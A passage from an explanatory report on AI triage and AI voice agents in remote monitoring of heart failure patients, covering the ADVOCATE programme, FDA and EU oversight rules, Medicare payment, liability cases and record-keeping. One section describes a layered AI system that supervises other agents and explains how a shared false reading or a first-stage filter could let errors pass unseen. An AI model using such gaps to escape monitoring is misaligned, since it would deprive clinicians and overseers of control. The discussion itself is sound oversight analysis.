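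The 80-year-old woman whose weight rose by 2.3 kg has more time than someone in cardiac arrest, but the first step is also easy. Software could ask her to weigh herself again without the heavier dressing gown and to report any breathlessness or swelling. If the alert was false, she would lose a few minutes. If she reported symptoms or didn't reply, the software could pass the case to a nurse.

It would be much riskier for the software to tell her to double her diuretic. A wrong dose could leave her dehydrated or damage her kidneys, and she might not notice the harm for days. Written instructions from her own doctor would reduce the risk, but the software would still have to detect when those instructions no longer suited her.

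Telling a patient that her readings "look fine" could also do harm by discouraging her from ringing her doctor if she felt worse. Software should therefore have more freedom to ask a patient for information or tell her to seek help than to tell her she doesn't need help.

### Phone calls by AI

An AI system that talks could do more than send a fixed message. Kim and colleagues suggest connecting Sentinel to voice agents, which would call patients, ask about symptoms, review their medicines and hand over to a clinician when necessary. They say this would need separate validation.

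It would, because Sentinel's results come from old readings and no patient spoke to it. A voice agent might mishear a drug name or accept "I'm fine" from someone who can barely finish the sentence. Nurses in the Irish and Belgian programme listened for that breathlessness. An agent would have to do the same over a poor phone line, with patients who may be deaf, confused or annoyed.

The best test would randomly assign patients with a flagged reading to a call from the agent or from a nurse. Researchers could then compare how many patients each reached, how soon, and how many of those told not to worry later deteriorated. Starting with actors would be safer, but it wouldn't show whether the agent misses symptoms in real patients.

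Much of the harm of a needless call is the nurse's time, so automating calls would also lower the threshold for contacting a patient. If automation made a needless call one-fifth as harmful, a threshold of 4.8% would fall to about 1%, and the clinic should call many more patients.

But a needless call would disturb the patient just as much as before. If a clinic counted only its own costs, it could call patients far too often.

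### ADVOCATE: a plan for heart failure

The US government is funding a much larger attempt. In September 2026, ARPA-H, its agency for high-risk health research, named the teams for its ADVOCATE programme, which aims to develop an FDA-authorised AI agent that looks after heart failure patients between visits, at any hour. The programme will cost $62.7 million over four years, including up to $33.7 million in the first.

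ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* describes AI agents that would take some actions themselves and refer other matters to clinicians. It lists appointments, medicines, diet and exercise among the things the agents should be able to adjust autonomously. Changing a medicine is much riskier than changing an appointment, which is easy to undo, so letting agents adjust medicines will need the strongest evidence.

Three companies are building competing agents. Atman Health's agent will talk to patients and choose the questions most likely to help with diagnosis. Tempus AI will add continuous monitoring to its existing patient app and run a deeper analysis when a patient's health changes. Updoc will let a language model talk to the patient, but every action must first pass a set of rules written by clinicians.

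Updoc's design is attractive because a persuasive conversation couldn't by itself change a prescription. But the rules can only check the information they receive, so if the agent wrongly records that a patient isn't dizzy, a rule against raising the dose in dizzy patients won't prevent the increase.

#### An AI to supervise the AI

Stanford University is building a separate system to monitor the agents once they are in use. It will first filter for unusual cases, then screen them with rules, and then use a more expensive AI agent to investigate them and explain its findings. This should let it monitor far more conversations than people could read.

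The same false reading can mislead both the agent and a supervisor that has the same data, and the first filter may never select the case. The system would therefore still need random audits by people.

ARPA-H has also arranged tests outside the companies. Duke University will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites, and Kaiser Permanente plans to use them across 21 medical centres. Kaiser will start in "shadow mode", in which the software analyses real patients' data without acting on its conclusions, and will also run randomised trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the agents' technical performance and clinical results.

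These trials could compare patients managed by an AI system with patients under existing care, a comparison that heart failure monitoring has lacked. ADVOCATE is still a plan, with no clinical results, and ARPA-H's estimate of $28 billion in annual savings assumes that the programme succeeds. The companies must apply to FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, by around September 2028, and FDA could still refuse authorisation.

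### What FDA allows

In the United States, FDA normally regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January that isn't legally binding, explains how the agency currently interprets the exemption.

To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet four criteria:

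- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from a sensor system.
- It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, symptoms and test results.
- It gives a health professional options or recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The criteria apply to simple threshold rules as well as AI systems.

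Much home monitoring has trouble meeting the first criterion because FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. The agency treats a single blood-pressure result as medical information and the stream of readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern, but it accepts a continuum between the two. In its examples, it counts hourly oxygen readings as a pattern but doesn't raise that objection to a heart failure tool that uses daily ones.

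The heart failure tool is a device anyway, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry can't properly review the software's advice and is more likely to accept it without checking. In the agency's March 2026 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency is no longer part of the third criterion but still counts under the fourth.

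FDA doesn't define "time-critical", which the law firm Covington criticises in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency's examples give some idea of what it considers time-critical.

| What the software does for a clinician | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease, using age and average daily steps | Not a device, if she can review the basis |
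| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Estimates the risk of a future cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts a heart failure admission from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure | Device |
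| Warns of deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart rate | Device |

The heart failure example closely describes the neural network that Hinrichs and colleagues trained on the TIM-HF2 data. It also shows that taking readings only once a day doesn't make a decision slow enough for the exemption.

#### Does Sentinel fit the guidance?

Kim and colleagues write that Sentinel "aligns with" FDA's guidance because it explains its reasoning, cites its data and has human oversight. These features match what the agency recommends under the fourth criterion. But if the claim means that Sentinel falls outside device regulation, it is probably wrong.

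Sentinel's emergency rating calls for contact within 60 minutes. FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanations are. The agency's examples of devices also include software that detects a life-threatening condition and alerts a clinician. Even Sentinel's "urgent" rating, with its 24-hour limit, looks more like the examples FDA regulates than those it doesn't.

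The readings that Sentinel clears create another problem under the fourth criterion, because clinicians never see those decisions and so can't review the basis for them.

Kim and colleagues also cite ADVOCATE as support for their regulatory approach. But ADVOCATE requires its companies to seek FDA authorisation, so it is stronger evidence that such agents need authorisation. AnsibleHealth isn't among the teams that ARPA-H chose.

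#### Software that advises patients

The exemption no longer applies once software gives its recommendations to patients or their carers. FDA treats such software as a device, though under other policies it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. A clinic therefore couldn't avoid regulation by letting an AI system advise patients directly, because the only route to an exemption requires a clinician.

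Software that counts as a medical device is legal, but its manufacturer may have to show FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it, as Google did with its watch. American rules therefore don't require a clinician to approve every contact, but they make software that acts alone harder to sell without first producing evidence that it works.

### Europe and the UK

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act classes AI in medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk.

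Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output of a medical system in advance. An AI agent could presumably call patients by itself if trained staff monitored it and could step in. A clinic would have trouble arguing that oversight was effective if one nurse with a stop button had to watch 5,000 conversations.

These duties don't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The EU had planned to introduce them in August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. Manufacturers must already comply with the EU's medical device rules, which cover software.

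In 2024, NICE recommended two algorithms, HeartLogic and TriageHF, as options for the UK health service to use with heart failure patients who have implanted heart devices. Both combine several measurements from the implant and alert a clinical team when a patient's risk rises. The team then decides whether to contact the patient.

NICE's recommendation therefore supports software that selects patients for clinicians to call, but it doesn't extend to software that makes the calls or changes treatment. The London atrial fibrillation ward divided the work between software and clinicians in the same way.

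### What Medicare pays for

A clinic may be allowed to use an AI caller but still have a financial reason not to. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, is an important source of income for monitoring services. Kim and colleagues cite more than 13.5 million Medicare remote monitoring services between 2019 and 2023.

Medicare pays separately for supplying the device and for managing the patient's treatment. Under the 2026 rules, the monthly management payment requires at least 20 minutes of work by clinicians or their staff. A smaller payment introduced that year requires at least 10 minutes. In both cases, the time must include a live, two-way conversation with the patient or a carer. Text messages don't meet that requirement, and time an AI system spends on the phone doesn't count toward the required minutes.

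These conditions protect patients from clinics that would collect the money and never speak to them. But they also reward clinics for using staff time, whether or not it helps. Nurses in the Rotterdam blood-pressure programme spent about 11 minutes per patient per month, which in the United States would just qualify for the smaller management payment. If an AI system handled half of that work equally well, staff time would fall below 10 minutes and the clinic would lose that payment.

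Medicare revises its fee schedule every year, so the rules for 2027 could change this calculation. Medicare could instead pay clinics a fixed monthly amount for each patient and require them to respond to urgent readings within a set time. Clinics could then keep the savings from automation, but Medicare would have to check that they were still answering the patients who needed a person.

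## Who is answerable when a call is not made?

Suppose the 80-year-old woman with heart failure takes her readings on a Saturday night. Her weight is up by another kilogram and her blood oxygen has fallen to 92%. Her clinic pays a contractor to run its monitoring service, and the contractor uses a manufacturer's AI system, which rates the readings harmless. No clinician sees them and nobody calls her. On Monday an ambulance takes her to hospital with fluid in her lungs.

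She could try to hold her clinician, the clinic, the contractor or the manufacturer liable, meaning they would have to compensate her. Her chances against each depend on what they had undertaken to do and whether a call would have made a difference.

### What the patient has to prove

Patients who sue over poor care usually claim negligence. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) explain that an American patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result.

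*The Virtual Physician*, Patrinos's analysis of Canadian law on remote monitoring, describes the standard of care as what a prudent and diligent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Courts don't expect perfection, and a doctor who makes an honest and intelligent error of judgement isn't negligent. The woman's admission on Monday therefore doesn't prove that anyone was negligent on Saturday.

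It may also be hard to establish what a prudent clinician would have done with the patient's readings. The clinicians in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about how urgent a reading was. A nurse who thought the Saturday readings could wait might easily find an expert witness who agreed.

Causation is another obstacle, because a patient must usually show that the missed call more likely than not caused her injury. If a call on Sunday would have had a 40% chance of keeping her out of hospital, she would probably lose. If the software wrongly cleared 100 patients like her, calls would have prevented about 40 admissions, but no patient could show that hers was probably one of them.

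### Does a clinic have to look at everything it receives?

A clinic that enrols a patient and asks for her readings almost certainly owes her a duty of care, but it is less clear how soon someone has to look at the readings.

Patrinos doesn't expect courts to make doctors watch every stream of data themselves. Doctors may delegate the work to nurses and technicians, but remain responsible for the patient's care. A court would probably consider whether those staff were suitably trained and knew when to involve a doctor, and how closely the doctor supervised them. Patrinos cites a Manitoba ruling that required doctors to have "reasonably effective" systems for reviewing and following up laboratory test results.

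Patrinos also argues that a doctor could be liable for overlooking a gradual decline that never triggered an alert. If courts agree, the lack of an alert won't be a complete defence.

The duty is less certain when the patient owns the device. According to CNA's *Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a guide from an American insurer, the law is still evolving on whether a doctor who recommends a consumer wearable without prescribing it has a duty to monitor its data. A doctor who suggests a smartwatch should therefore tell the patient whether anyone at the clinic will look at the readings.

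#### What the courts have decided

Patrinos searched a Canadian legal database in November 2023 and found no liability cases about remote patient monitoring. No later ruling on a missed reading from a patient's home is known, though one may exist. Many claims also settle before a court rules.

In March 2025, a 61-year-old American woman complained that her cardiologist hadn't acted on abnormal rhythms from a portable heart monitor before she had a stroke. COPIC's *Risks Associated with Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* reports that she threatened to sue, but her complaint isn't evidence that the cardiologist was at fault.

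*Failure to Address Cardiac Event Monitor Findings Increases Risk of Death* (2026), a malpractice insurer's account published by the American College of Cardiology, describes a fatal case in which a patient went home after surgery with a heart monitor. The monitor recorded episodes of ventricular tachycardia and heart block, but the cardiologist did not review the findings for six weeks. Staff left the patient a voicemail saying that the monitor showed nothing new.

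The patient later had a heart attack and died. Doctors found that three or four major arteries had narrowed by 85 to 90%, which a rhythm monitor can't measure, so a prompt review might not have prevented the death. But a separate scan had shown that the heart was pumping very weakly, and the insurer thinks this result could have led to urgent treatment. The patient had also left a clinic appointment because of the long wait, and the next one was three months away.

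This was a malpractice claim, not a court ruling, so it sets no legal standard, but it shows how many people can contribute to one missed warning.

### If nobody saw the reading

In the original Saturday case, the woman's clinician was at home and never received the readings. It would be hard to show that the clinician had been negligent, unless she was on call or had approved an unsafe system.

The clinic is easier to challenge, because it chose to let software clear readings that no one would see. A court could ask whether the clinic had tested the software on patients like its own, checked a sample of cleared readings, and arranged weekend cover. The court would have little established practice to compare the clinic's conduct with.

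Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals judge an AI tool's risk partly by how likely someone is to catch its errors before they harm a patient. The Saturday arrangement is risky by that measure because nobody was checking for errors. But they also note that failing to adopt useful technology could eventually count as harmful. If software like this proves better than a weekend with no review, a clinic might one day have to explain why it doesn't use it.

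Whether the contractor is answerable depends heavily on its agreement with the clinic. If it had promised to have a monitoring technician look at every oxygen reading below 93%, failing to do so would be strong evidence against it. ACC advises clinics to sign agreements with monitoring companies, to list in them the "red alert" rhythms that need immediate review, and to check every quarter that the arrangement works. The contractor could also be at fault if its system had lost the readings before anyone could judge them, as Philips's system did with some heart recordings.

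#### The manufacturer

The woman might also bring a product liability claim, which concerns harm from a defective product. A product may be defective because of how the company designed or made it, or because the company failed to warn users of its dangers.

Injury claims involving software have been difficult in the United States. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, both in and outside medicine. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it isn't a physical object. Federal law blocks injury claims in state courts for some devices that the FDA has authorised. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable.

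The patient usually has to identify a specific flaw in the software, and showing that it gave a wrong answer isn't enough. This is especially hard with a neural network, because even its developers may not know why it rated her readings harmless.

A missed reading doesn't necessarily mean the product is defective. If a company truthfully says that its system finds 90% of readings needing action, customers should expect it to miss the other 10%. The woman would have a stronger case if she could show that the system ignored falling oxygen, or that it missed far more cases in patients like her than the company had disclosed.

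### If a clinician agreed with the software

If an on-call nurse opens the readings, sees that the software has rated them harmless, and closes them without calling the patient, she has made a decision about that patient. She could be liable if a reasonable nurse would have called. The clinic, as her employer, would usually be liable for her negligence.

Her approval might or might not protect the manufacturer. Two American rulings on other kinds of medical software suggest how courts could approach this.

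#### Thirty orders on one screen

*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, concerned a 25-year-old man who had his gall bladder removed at a Virginia hospital. He had sleep apnoea, so his surgeon wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously overnight. She placed the order through Cerner's software at 4:34 p.m.

One of the surgeon's menu choices set the start time to 10 the next morning, a default the hospital had introduced to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 pm, in a display built by Cerner that the hospital couldn't change. The real start time appeared on a second screen, in the last of 30 orders. She would have had to scroll to read all the details, but the software let her approve the orders as a group, and she did.

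Nobody monitored the man's oxygen continuously that night. The surgeon found him in respiratory distress the next morning, and he suffered brain damage. The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled, and a lower court rejected the claims against Cerner.

The appeals court voted two to one to send those claims back for trial. It held that a jury could find the software defective, and that an injury can have more than one cause, so the plaintiff didn't have to rule out mistakes by others. The court didn't find Cerner liable, and its ruling isn't binding precedent. But the ruling suggests that a clinician's approval may not protect a manufacturer if the design made an error easy to overlook.

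#### A report that said "normal"

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (FindLaw), a 2023 ruling by Alabama's highest court, was more favorable to the company. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, had a heart screening because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff performed the tests, and HeartWise entered the measurements into its software, which reported that his heart ultrasound was within the normal range. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images.

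According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an arrhythmia caused by a congenital heart condition.

HeartWise's licence gave the clinic the final decision on patient care, and the court rejected the negligence claim against the company. The court did consider HeartWise responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's criteria, but Sampson's widow hadn't alleged a failure in either and had no evidence of one. A patient who could prove that triage software used inaccurate criteria might therefore have a stronger claim, even if the contract left the final decision to a nurse.

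The court also let a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising continue, so a company that promises patients more than its contract with the clinic provides could still face a fraud claim. The negligence claims against the doctors continued too, but only because the doctors had never asked the lower court to dismiss them, so the ruling doesn't establish that they should have questioned the report.

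HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a legal commentary, cites the case as evidence that contracts can help defendants. It suggests that describing AI as an addition to a clinician's judgement, not a replacement for it, could reduce the risk of litigation. That description is fair if the clinician has time to judge, but otherwise it mainly shifts the blame to her.

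Clinics can also negotiate liability in their contracts. Mello and Guha recommend that the developer pay for errors in the software's output and the hospital pay for errors in how it uses the software. Such terms would settle most of the Saturday case between the companies, though the woman would still have to prove her claim.

### If a clinician overruled a correct alert

In the last version, the software rates the readings urgent and the nurse dismisses the alert. The case against her is clearest here, because she had the warning and there is a record of it.

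The nurse still wouldn't automatically be negligent. Mello and Guha explain that a patient suing a doctor must show that the decision to follow or depart from the software was unreasonable. The nurse may have rung the woman on Friday and learned that her scale was faulty. Or she may have dismissed the alert in two seconds because the previous forty were false, and a court could then ask why the clinic had accepted a service with so many false alerts.

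Courts can divide the blame. In a case about heart test results that nobody acted on properly, a jury assigned 80% of the fault to the cardiologist and 20% to the hospital. *Misreading of Test Results Causes More Harm, Results in $3.5 Million Verdict* reports that an appeals court upheld the result. The case didn't involve home monitoring, but a jury could divide responsibility for the Saturday decision the same way.

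| | Nobody saw the reading | Clinician agreed that it was harmless | Clinician overruled a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Probably not liable, unless on call or responsible for an unsafe system | Liable if a reasonable clinician would have called | Same test, but the ignored warning is evidence against her |
| Clinic | Liable if leaving the reading unseen was unreasonable | Usually answers for its employee, and for an unsafe workload | Same |
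| Contractor | Liable if it failed to provide a review it had promised | Possibly liable if it withheld information she needed | Probably not liable if it delivered the alert promptly |
| Manufacturer | Liable if a defect caused the wrong rating | Still possibly liable, despite her approval | Probably not liable, unless the alert's design misled her |

The table assumes that a call would have prevented the harm. If it wouldn't have, a negligence claim fails in every column.

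### The EU's new rules

European patients may soon find it easier to sue the manufacturer. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The directive covers AI and other software, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, so the woman wouldn't have to argue that software is a product.

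The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An official correction moved this date forward by a day. If the woman's clinic had been using the same product since 2025, the older rules would presumably still apply, so both sets could remain in force for years.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws. By about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait to rely on the new rules against a company.

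The patient must still prove that the product was defective and caused her injury. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The manufacturer can then try to disprove them, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand. If the product uses an opaque neural network, these two changes could help the patient more than no longer having to prove fault.

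In many countries, manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they released the product. A company might use this defence if its AI system misread an unusual combination of weight and oxygen readings. The defence would be less convincing if ordinary testing on heart failure patients would have revealed the problem. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

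The Directive concerns products, so a claim that the nurse or clinic was careless would still depend on national law.

### Is anyone to blame?

The woman may fail to win compensation from anyone and still feel that someone wronged her. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. With a learning machine, the manufacturer and the operator may both be unable to do so.

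The Saturday case seems to fit, because no engineer wrote a rule classifying this patient's readings as harmless, the clinic never saw them, and the nurse was asleep.

But people can predict how often a system will be wrong without knowing which readings it will get wrong. A clinic that tests its software may learn that 1 in 1,000 of the readings it clears needed action. If the clinic then decides that no one will look at cleared readings, it is responsible for accepting those errors, whether or not the decision was reasonable. Matthias's argument is also stronger for a system that keeps learning during use than for a fixed model, which people can test before relying on it.

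A gap in responsibility could remain if the software failed in a way that no sensible test would have revealed. The harm would then be like a rare side effect of a properly tested drug, where the patient may deserve help even though nobody is to blame.

#### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake, in which people blame someone who had little control. She argues that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

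A nurse who agreed with the software that a patient didn't need a call risks being held solely responsible. Her name is on the decision, while the patient's record doesn't mention the people who chose the alert limits, designed the screen and gave her 300 other readings to review. A contract that leaves every final decision to the clinic makes it even easier to end the inquiry with her.

The Cerner case shows that courts don't always stop there. But the hospital, the surgeon's employer and the software company could all afford lawyers, and a nurse facing her manager may have less protection.

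It would be equally wrong to excuse every clinician who works with AI. If the nurse had plenty of time, could see that the woman's oxygen was falling, and closed the alert to finish her shift early, she deserves blame. Elish's argument applies to the extent that the nurse had no real chance to do better.

#### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias is that a person or institution can accept responsibility beforehand, even without control over each error. The clinic could promise to investigate every serious missed reading, tell the patient what it found, and compensate her for preventable harm without making her prove who was careless.

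This would give the woman somewhere to go on Monday. It would also put the cost on an organisation that can hire a weekend nurse, change the alert limits or stop using the software. The clinic could then recover money from the contractor or manufacturer under its contracts.

The weakness of this solution is that an institution can treat compensation as an ordinary business expense. If compensating patients costs less than employing a weekend nurse, the clinic may keep paying instead of hiring one. The clinic should therefore also promise to publish its errors and name someone with the power to suspend the service. Its promise shouldn't shield an individual who was reckless.

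### A named doctor with 300 alerts

A clinic might try to settle who is answerable by having one doctor decide on every alert. Suppose she has two hours a day for 300 alerts, or 24 seconds each. If she is wrong about 1 in 100, which would be very good, she makes three mistakes a day and about 660 in a year of 220 working days.

If a doctor decided when to contact patients, the clinic would always know whose decision it was. But blaming her for a missed call wouldn't make the next patient safer, because her replacement would have the same 24 seconds to decide. Most of the errors would come from the workload, so the person who set it should answer for them too.

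Naming a doctor as the person answerable would be more useful if she ran the whole service. She could fairly answer for its alert limits, staffing and audits if she had the authority to change them and to refuse new patients when the staff couldn't cope. She would answer for individual alerts only when she had enough time and information to judge them.

A clinic can test whether the doctor it names as responsible has real authority by asking what would happen if she said there were too many alerts to review safely. If she would have to approve them anyway, she would be blamed for missed calls without having the authority to make the review safe.

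### What patients should know beforehand

What the woman did on Sunday also matters. If she felt breathless but waited because nobody had called, the clinic's earlier advice could affect both her safety and her claim.

Canadian doctors must tell patients about the important risks of a treatment. In most provinces, Patrinos explains, they must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know, given how likely and how serious the harm is. Quebec's courts ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and have often used a probability of 1% as a guide.

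The risk of a missed warning can look very different over a year. Suppose that software wrongly clears 1 in 1,000 of a patient's readings and she sends one a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31.

Most of those errors might do no harm, but a patient would probably want to know about a risk of nearly one in three.

Cleveland Clinic gives plain advice in *What is remote device monitoring?*, which it asks patients with pacemakers and defibrillators to read before they enrol. It warns them that "Your monitor does not watch your heart rhythm 24/7", and advises them to call 911 if they have symptoms and to ring the clinic in business hours about less urgent problems.

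A clinic that uses AI also needs to explain what the software does. It could tell the woman: "Software checks your readings at any hour. Nurses see only the ones it flags, and only from nine to five on weekdays. The software sometimes misses problems, so not getting a call doesn't mean you are well. If you feel worse, get help."

*Remote patient monitoring*, by the malpractice insurer TMLT, suggests that patients might sign a statement that they understand the service's hours and limits. They should also learn which readings are an emergency and what to do about them. A signature is useful evidence that someone gave the advice, but it doesn't show that the patient understood it. Patrinos expects courts to examine whether doctors explained these limits in simple language and made sure that patients could follow the instructions. A nurse could ask the woman what she would do if she became breathless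 on a Sunday, and correct her if she said she would wait for a call.

Telling patients about a service's limits doesn't make a poor service acceptable. A clinic that tells patients it ignores dangerous readings all weekend has been honest, but collecting the readings may still have been unreasonable.

Patients' preferences complicate this. In the Irish and Belgian programme, some patients found the nurses' attention reassuring and one woman found it stressful. They were describing nurses, so their views can't show how many patients would accept software clearing a reading that no person has seen.

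When patients enrol, clinics should ask whether they want a person or software to check their readings. A patient who would accept software on weekdays might want a person to check her readings on the weekend after she leaves hospital. If the clinic can't offer that, it should say so and let her decide whether the monitoring is still worth having.

### Records that make the decision reviewable

By Monday, the people involved may remember Saturday night differently, or not at all. To find out what happened, an investigator would need a record made at the time, including:

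- the readings, and when the patient took them, the service received them and anyone opened them
- the software version, alert limits and written instructions in use that night
- the data that the software consulted, its rating and its stated reasons
- what the clinician could see, what she decided and why
- every attempted call and what the patient said
- who was on duty and how many other alerts were waiting
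- what happened to the patient afterwards.

The clinic needs these records for cleared readings as well as flagged ones. Otherwise the original Saturday decision, which no clinician saw, would be the hardest to investigate.

Running the software again on Monday wouldn't replace Saturday's records. Sentinel doesn't always give the same reading the same rating, so a second run might produce an alert that didn't exist on Saturday. The patient's file may also contain new notes by then. Saving the software's explanation isn't enough either, because a fluent explanation can leave out the fact that should have changed the rating, and the investigator needs the underlying data to check it.

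Clinicians need an easy way to record why they didn't call. In the Philadelphia blood-pressure trial, they rarely recorded a reason for taking no action. A short menu with room for a note would help, as long as it doesn't select a reason by default.

The Doctors Company's *Remote Patient Monitoring* advises practices to assign responsibility for reviewing data and to plan for alerts outside working hours and on holidays. If a practice keeps each night's rota with the alert records, an investigator can check whether the plan was followed. If a nurse ignored her only alert for three hours, the problem may be her conduct, but if she had 80 alerts and was the only person on duty, the investigator should speak to whoever wrote the rota.
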